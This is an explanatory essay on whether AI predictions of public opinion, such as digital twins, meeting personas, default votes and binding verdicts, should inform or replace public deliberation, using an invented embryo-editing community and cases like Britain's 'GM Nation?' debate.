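In *What AI Can’t Do for Democracy*, Berliner, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, doubts that better information would change much. He accepts that politicians sometimes misjudge what people want, but thinks they are often unresponsive because the distribution of power gives them no incentive to respond. More consultation can then create an appearance of legitimacy and distract from this problem. Eubanks (2025), in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, similarly questions the premise that democracy is an information system.

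Whether this applies depends on why an official got the public's verdict wrong. An official who mistook the 65.1% support in the hall for the community's opinion would benefit from a model that gave 48.8%, but one who wanted the organized supporters' donations would ignore the model or keep it secret. Gilens and Page found a link between affluent support and American policy. If donations and lobbying explain that link, a more accurate estimate of everyone else's opinion would not remove it. Berliner concedes that citizens can help where officials want to learn, for example by pointing out problems nobody in government had noticed.

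His argument counts against the inclusion argument more than it supports the relocation objection. It implies that power would stay with people who can already ignore the public. It supports the strong claim only if a model gives those people a new advantage, such as letting them say that the public agrees with them.

### Replies to the strong claim

Supporters of prediction can point out that a model would take no power from absent people that they were using. In the invented community, 957 of the 1,000 adults stay away from the hearing. This argument is good for people who could not have come, such as a deaf signer without an interpreter or someone not yet born, but weaker for people who could. A man who has skipped every hearing so far can still attend when the ministry proposes something that alarms him. If the ministry stopped holding hearings, he would lose that option, and the 43 adults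 who do attend would lose more.

If the model were published, critics could also change the weights, leave out a source of data or reword the question, and report whether the predicted verdict changed, which no hearing lets them do. They would soon discover that 48.8% was too close to call. This counts against the strong claim, because publication would spread the power to test assumptions well beyond the ministry and its contractor. But a rerun repeats the calculation, so it could reproduce the same 50-point error about deaf signers every time, whereas a recount of votes goes back to the ballots that people cast.

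The most direct reply is to let people inspect and correct their own twins. If a signer's twin predicted that she would approve of editing, she could see that prediction and change the answer to no, which would restore some of her control. Checking a twin takes less time than attending a hearing, and she could do it from home in sign language if the ministry provided for that.

Unequal participation could still return at this stage. Suppose the twins of 100 people who approve of editing wrongly say no, and the twins of 100 opponents wrongly say yes. The mistakes cancel out, so the number of yes answers is still 488. If a well-organized campaign leads 20 of these approvers but only five of these opponents to correct their twins, the number rises to 503. The verdict would then be wrong, even though every correction was accurate. To prevent this, the ministry would have to seek out a random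 sample of people, including those who never respond to campaigns, and have them check their twins, which would itself be a public process.

### What would make the strong claim false

Agnew and colleagues suggest that replacing participants with a model would be more acceptable if the participants helped to set the agenda, supervised their substitutes and could seek redress. For a public decision, these conditions depend on who owns the model, who can dismiss its operators, what the operators publish and who hears appeals.

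Nobody with a stake in the verdict should be able to alter or withdraw the model. An independent public body could hold a fixed copy and let rival groups run their own versions, as the French protesters ran their own consultation. If the laboratory kept the only copy, it could change the model between decisions without telling anyone.

The body would have to publish the question, the list of people with standing, the target and the weights before the first run, and then the result of every run. Officials could then no longer run the prediction ten times and report only a favourable result, or choose how many future people to count after seeing which number gave them a majority. Individual predictions should stay private, so independent auditors would need confidential access to them.

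People and groups would need to be able to appeal to a body other than the ministry, and a successful appeal would need to be able to suspend the verdict. People would also need the right to refuse a twin, but using it could reduce their influence if the ministry simply left them out. If all 20 deaf signers refused, for example, predicted support for editing would rise slightly, because most of them oppose it. To avoid punishing a boycott, the ministry could treat refusal by much of a group as a sign that it had to talk to that group in person.

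Finally, the public would have to be able to dismiss the people who run the model and to end its use. Voters could do this through an elected council or a referendum. A predicted vote on whether to keep the model would not be enough, because the people whose power was in question would produce the prediction.

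## Choosing between repairing the process, advising it and replacing it

In the invented community, the model overestimates support for embryo editing by 3.6 points, compared with 16.3 for the hearing. But a ministry that can pay for a model can often pay to improve the hearing instead, so it should compare the model's prediction with the best public process the same money would buy, as well as with its current one.

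### Choosing participants by lottery

A lottery removes the advantage that organized supporters get from turning up more often. If the ministry drew 43 of the 1,000 adults at random and all of them came, average support on such panels would be 48.8%, the true figure. But support on a single panel would typically differ from that figure by about 7.5 points, and about 44% of panels would have a majority in favour. A random survey of 400 adults would typically be off by about two points, so a ministry that only wants a number should compare the prediction with a survey. Panels are better for learning people's reasons and the conditions they would attach, as the British jury on embryo editing showed.

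A lottery doesn't guarantee a small group a place. A panel of 43 would have 43 × 0.02 = 0.86 deaf signers on average, and the chance of having none is:

957/1,000 × 956/999 × … × 938/981 ≈ 41%

Each of the 20 fractions is the chance that one more signer is not drawn. Only about one panel in five would have two or more signers.

Organizers usually address this with quotas, which fix how many members of each group a panel must have. When few members of a group volunteer, a quota gives them better odds than other volunteers. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms that meet the quotas while keeping people's chances as equal as possible. The software finds many panels that satisfy every quota and picks one by lottery. Suppose 100 people volunteer, four of them deaf signers, and the panel of 43 must include exactly two signers.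 Each signer then has a 50% chance of a seat, and each of the others can have a chance of 41/96, or 43%. With overlapping quotas for age, sex and district as well, nobody could work out the fairest odds by hand.

The algorithm can choose only among people who volunteer. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reports that acceptance rates for citizens' assemblies are typically around 8 to 13%. Suppose the ministry invites 430 adults at random, and 12% of those who approve of editing accept, compared with 8% of those who disapprove. About 43 people would come, and 58.8% of them would approve. Quotas for age, sex and deafness would not correct this if, within each of those groups, supporters were more likely to accept. A quota for opinion might correct it. Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly that met in 2020, had a quota for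 how worried people were about climate change.

### Payment, interpreters, separate meetings and reserved seats

Paying participants helps people who would otherwise lose a day's wages or have to hire a carer, though the ministry would need to make sure the payment didn't reduce anyone's disability benefits. If interpreters raised attendance among deaf signers at the open hearing from 5% to 20%, four signers would come instead of one. Officials would hear much more from deaf signers but would still get the public's verdict wrong, because organized supporters would still make up more than 40% of the room.

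| Process | Average support among participants | Average number of deaf signers |
|---|---|---|
| Open hearing | 65.1% | 1 |
| Open hearing with interpreters | 61.5% | 4 |
| Random invitations that supporters accept more often | 58.8% | 0.7 |
| Random panel of 43, everyone accepts | 48.8% | 0.86 |
| Random panel with four seats reserved for deaf signers | 45.9%, or 48.8% after weighting | 4 |

Four sign language users among 46 people might still say little. A separate meeting in sign language would let them talk to each other without an interpreter and find out where they disagree. The political theorist Nancy Fraser argued in 1990 that subordinated groups have repeatedly benefited from forums of their own, where they can work out their interests before they address everyone else. But officials might file away the report of the separate meeting and hold the real discussion without the people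 who wrote it.

Reserved seats reduce that danger. Uganda's parliament, for example, has seats for representatives of disabled people. If the ministry reserved four of the 43 panel seats for deaf signers, they would hold 9.3% of the seats but make up only 2% of the population, which would lower average support on the panel to 45.9%. The ministry could correct for this by weighting each group's approval by its share of the population. The signers would then have more chance to speak, but their views wouldn't get extra weight in the total. Even so, four signers chosen at random would have a 63% chance of including neither of the two who approve, so officials shouldn't assume that all 20 signers agree just because the four on the panel do.

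### AI that helps real people take part

Some uses of AI help people take part without predicting anyone's answer. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project that develops tools for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project found that 92% to 96% of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. Its software rewrote a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" to describe how long babies were expected to live.

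Sharoff adds that a language model can help someone turn a personal story into the structured argument that officials expect. This makes the demand for reasoned argument, which Young criticized, easier to meet but doesn't remove it. Such help is still much safer than prediction, because a deaf woman could read and change the text before submitting it.

The OECD warns that language models perform worse in languages with little training data, so officials may give less weight to what people say in those languages. Sign languages, which have no widely used written form, are probably among those the models handle worst.

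Minority views can also disappear when a ministry asks a model to summarize what people said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 language models and found that they persistently underrepresented minority positions. The researchers collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions, had 4,500 people judge summaries of them, and trained a smaller model to imitate those judgements and evaluate the 18 models. A ministry could pay for interpreters and reserve four seats, then lose the signers' objections in the summary. One precaution is to summarize each group's contributions separately and ask some of its members whether the summary is right.

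### Open meetings and recruited groups in "GM Nation?"

In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?", which an independent board oversaw from 3 June to 18 July. One of the board's aims was to involve people "whose voice has not yet been heard". *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, describes how it combined open and recruited participation. Anyone could attend the open meetings, most of them organized by local groups, and an estimated 20,000 people did. The organizers also received 36,553 completed questionnaires. They recruited another 77 people, chosen as a broad cross-section of the population, into ten discussion groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart,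 and between meetings its members looked into the subject and kept diaries.

Among questionnaire respondents, 54% said GM crops should never be grown in the UK and only 2% found them acceptable in any circumstances, according to the campaign group GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*. The recruited groups also opposed early commercial growing, but they preferred delay to a permanent ban and were less certain of their views. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that over the two weeks they became more convinced of possible medical benefits and also more worried about the risks.

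The organizers presented the recruited groups as a check on the open meetings, and concluded that the general public was not a completely different audience from the activists. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend disputed this in a letter to *Nature*. The organizers then played down the claim and stressed that the groups had shown how opinions develop. The groups' 77 members were too few to settle the argument, because even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

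The evaluators commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI straight after the debate. In it, 36% opposed GM food, 13% were in favour and about two in five were neither, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The 36% and the 54% come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the bias. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making*, made a fairer comparison by setting the open questionnaires against equivalent answers from a representative sample of 1,363 people. They concluded that the open responses were not fully representative, because many people were ambivalent rather than simply opposed. But people were worried, as the debate had shown. In the MORI survey, 85% thought too little was known about the long-term health effects.

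The summary of TSO's *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) says the debate failed to reach beyond a self-selecting group who already had views about GM. A parliamentary committee blamed the government for giving the debate too little money and an "absurdly tight deadline".

A model trained on the 36,553 questionnaires would have learned the opinions of the same people who filled them in. The survey of 1,363 people exposed the problem without AI, and Pidgeon and colleagues recommend including such surveys as standard where officials want to know what the wider public thinks. The recruited groups showed how people's views changed once they had time to look into the subject, which the survey could not show. A ministry deciding on embryo editing could use both a survey and recruited groups, and allow more time for them.

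### Predictions as knowledge and predictions as procedure

Some people will stay away from even the best process, and a prediction might help officials take account of their views. Lim and Savulescu (2026), in *AI preference prediction and policy making*, distinguish between using AI as a source of knowledge and using it as part of the procedure. A minister who reads a prediction before deciding is using it as knowledge, and can ignore it if real people contradict it. If the prediction instead counts as a vote, it is part of the procedure, and its errors directly affect the result.

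Lim and Savulescu suggest that policymakers could use AI to look for likely objections to a policy, check their own beliefs about what people will accept, and justify their proposals. Justification is the riskiest of these uses, because an official who has already decided has a reason to mention only favourable predictions.

A ministry could use predictions in five ways, which the following sections take in order of how much power they give the model.

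### Finding who is missing

The model has the least influence when organizers use it only to decide whom to contact. It might estimate which residents are unlikely to answer an invitation. The ministry then visits those residents or sends an interpreter, and the residents speak for themselves.

Officials often don't need AI to decide where to recruit participants. In Rotterdam, turnout in the 2022 elections was 60% in one district and 21% in another, which is enough to show where to knock on doors. A model is worth buying only if it improves on such records. The ministry could test this by sending half of its outreach staff to areas based on the model's recommendations and half based on turnout figures, then comparing how many new participants each half recruits.

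The typical failure is to miss a group that the data don't record. The model's output wouldn't reveal the omission, so the ministry would have to publish the list of groups it had looked for and invite any missing group to come forward. A mistake at this stage does little damage, because a wasted visit harms nobody and an overlooked group is no worse off than before.

### Screening a proposal for objections

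Before a hearing, the ministry could ask a model what different people might dislike about a draft law on embryo editing. Officials could then fix some problems before growing attached to the draft. Lim and Savulescu's distinction between predicting preferences and inferring values is useful here. An official who reads that most deaf signers would oppose the draft learns only to expect trouble, but one who reads that some would fear their children's school will close can see a possible change to the law.

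The ministry could test how well a model predicts objections by giving it old proposals and counting how many of the objections people later raised were on its list. The proposals should be ones not covered in the model's training data. The ministry should also count separately for each group, because a model that found 90% of all objections might have found none of those that only disabled people raised.

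A screening model will probably handle familiar objections better than unusual ones, and an official may take a short list as proof that few people object. The OECD calls the wider problem automation bias, in which civil servants rely too much on AI and stop noticing its mistakes. The ministry can discover a missed objection when someone raises it at the hearing, but only if it still holds one. A sensible rule is to let officials use a prediction to add an objection to the agenda but never to remove one.

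### Speaking in a meeting

A model has more influence if it takes part in the discussion. For the master's thesis *Filling the Empty Chair*, Blom (2025) worked with the city of Rotterdam to build "digital representatives", AI personas that listened and spoke in meetings about local policy. Blom wanted to stop residents' views from losing detail as they passed through the city's paperwork. In one project, children had described in detail what they wanted from the city's housing, and the final report reduced this to three general recommendations.

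Personas based on long interviews kept the detail of what people had said and influenced the discussion, while those based on ordinary municipal documents were inadequate. In a test with civil servants, the personas challenged assumptions about what communities needed. The civil servants worried about accuracy and about simulations replacing direct contact with residents.

The study is small, and Blom found interviewees through his own social network, so they were probably easier to reach than the people the city usually misses. The study also suggests a simpler repair. If a persona is useful because it draws on a good interview, the city could give officials the interview itself or invite the person interviewed.

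A persona, like a digital twin, can be fluent and wrong. The organizers could detect its errors by recording the meeting and asking the people it represents to mark every statement they would not have made. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, warns that AI mediation can lose legitimacy when participants can't contest how it represents them. Future generations can't check a persona this way, so one that speaks for them should only raise questions.

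### Casting a default vote that the person can change

A default vote is a predicted vote that counts unless the person changes it. It would include people too busy to take part and still let them overrule the model. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) imagines giving every citizen an AI delegate that votes on each law, and each citizen decides how much freedom their delegate has. Lavi worries most that powerful people would have to set up the system and then give up their power to it.

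*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on a public website. An AI agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and joins discussions when it judges that it has enough information. It writes an opinion, can propose a statement for the group to adopt, and ranks the proposed statements. The Schulze method, a voting rule, then picks a winner by comparing the statements in pairs. Users can correct anything their agent has said, and the site immediately recalculates the result. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

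Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only eight had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have checked. In their blog post *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys say that people don't bother to check when the result won't change anything. More people might check before a real vote on embryo editing, but low turnout in real votes is a reason to doubt it.

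There are signs that the agents needed checking. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649, although there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with more stored information about their users did not write more distinctive opinions. These results suggest that the language model's tendencies were replacing the users' views, although users who agree could also produce similar opinions.

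The interview can influence the answer too. Low and Duys point out that a parent will lean towards banning social media for under-15s after answering a question about children's mental health online, but against a ban after one about whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

Agreement among agents may also be less useful than it looks. Two other AI models judged that the site's method produced the statements that best represented the participants. But the statements averaged about 2 on a five-point scale for how easily a policymaker could act on them, which means they gave a direction without specifics. A statement that society should approach embryo editing with care might be judged the most representative, but the ministry still wouldn't know from it whether to permit embryo editing.

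Suppose a model assigns a default vote of yes to ten of the deaf signers who disapprove of editing. If only 9% of them correct it, about one of the ten errors will disappear, and the ministry will count the other nine signers as supporters because they said nothing. As with digital twins, the ministry would have to survey a random sample of people who never respond, and get their answers before showing them the predictions. It could also publish separate totals for votes that people had confirmed and for untouched predictions. If the two differed a lot, the result would depend on people who might not know about their default votes.

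Counting only confirmed votes is safer still. The model fills in a draft ballot, as tax software fills in a form, and a person has to approve it. This saves much of the time that default votes would save, but it leaves out the people who never respond, whom default votes were supposed to include. Low and Duys themselves accept that knowing what someone would prefer is far from having a mandate to act for them.

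### Giving the binding verdict

The most powerful use of a predicted verdict is to make it the final decision. This would be fast and could include everyone, but it would require the strongest evidence that the prediction is accurate for every group, and independent control of the model.

Revel and Pénigaud argue against binding use even for a system that works from people's own written opinions. They share the objection that people can follow a count of votes but not the workings of a language model, and add that a model can't be held accountable for its decision as an elected official can. Their main objection is that the people have no single will that a better instrument could measure. Any account of what the people want is one of several, and citizens must be free to reject it. A government that treated one account as final could claim to speak for the public while dismissing opponents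 who are part of it. They conclude that binding use would be "profoundly disempowering", but they think AI summaries of people's considered opinions could help a society understand itself. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, make a similar distinction, but would use language models to improve informal public debate.

The argument about a single will also applies to referendums, because a different question or voting rule can produce a different winner. But the losers of a referendum can campaign for another one without waiting for somebody to update a model.

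A wrong binding verdict might also go unnoticed, because no real vote would follow to contradict it. The community could check the model by holding real votes on randomly chosen questions, but it would need many. If the model were wrong on one question in ten, five real votes would have only a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of exposing at least one mistake, and a 90% chance would take 22 votes. Governments may not be ready for this kind of supervision. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation properly, and the OECD found that 32 of the 50 cases it studied of AI in citizen participation were pilots or one-off projects.

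Binding predictions make the most sense for frequent, minor and reversible decisions among people who have agreed to the method. Even 412 Food Rescue, which made many such decisions, left the final choice to its staff. Permitting embryo editing would be a rare, major and irreversible decision, and the descendants who inherited the changes would not have agreed to the method.

### When the alternative is no process at all

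Low and Duys reply to critics that their agents are meant for decisions that would otherwise be made without consulting anyone, because consultation costs too much. This is a fair point, since a tenants' committee won't convene a citizens' assembly about its bins, and a rough prediction of what absent tenants think may be better than a guess by whoever turned up. The OECD also counts excessive caution about AI as a risk, because governments that avoid it altogether may reach fewer people than they could.

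The people who buy the prediction also decide what is too expensive. Once a ministry has a cheap model, it may come to see an assembly it would have held last year as unaffordable. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* gives another reason not to judge by cost alone. Participants in assemblies develop civic skills, and too much automation could prevent that. Even a free prediction that exactly matched an assembly's recommendation would not give people practice in those skills.

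For a public deliberation on embryo editing, a ministry could invite people at random with quotas, pay them, provide interpreters, reserve several seats for deaf signers and run a survey alongside. It could use an AI model to look for absent groups and overlooked objections. A legislature that voters can vote out would still make the final decision.

### Questions for anyone offered a predicted verdict

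1. What else would the money buy? Ask for the price of a random survey and of a paid panel with interpreters.
2. Does the model estimate what a hearing would decide, what people think now, or what they would think after discussion? Whom does it count?
3. How many members of each small group did the builders ask about this subject, and how wrong was the model about them?
4. Is it more accurate than assuming that every group has the same opinion as the whole public?
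5. Can people see and change the answer the model gives for them, and how many have done so?
6. Who chose the wording and the weights, and will they publish every run?
7. What will happen if the people concerned say the prediction is wrong? Get the answer in writing before anyone sees the result.
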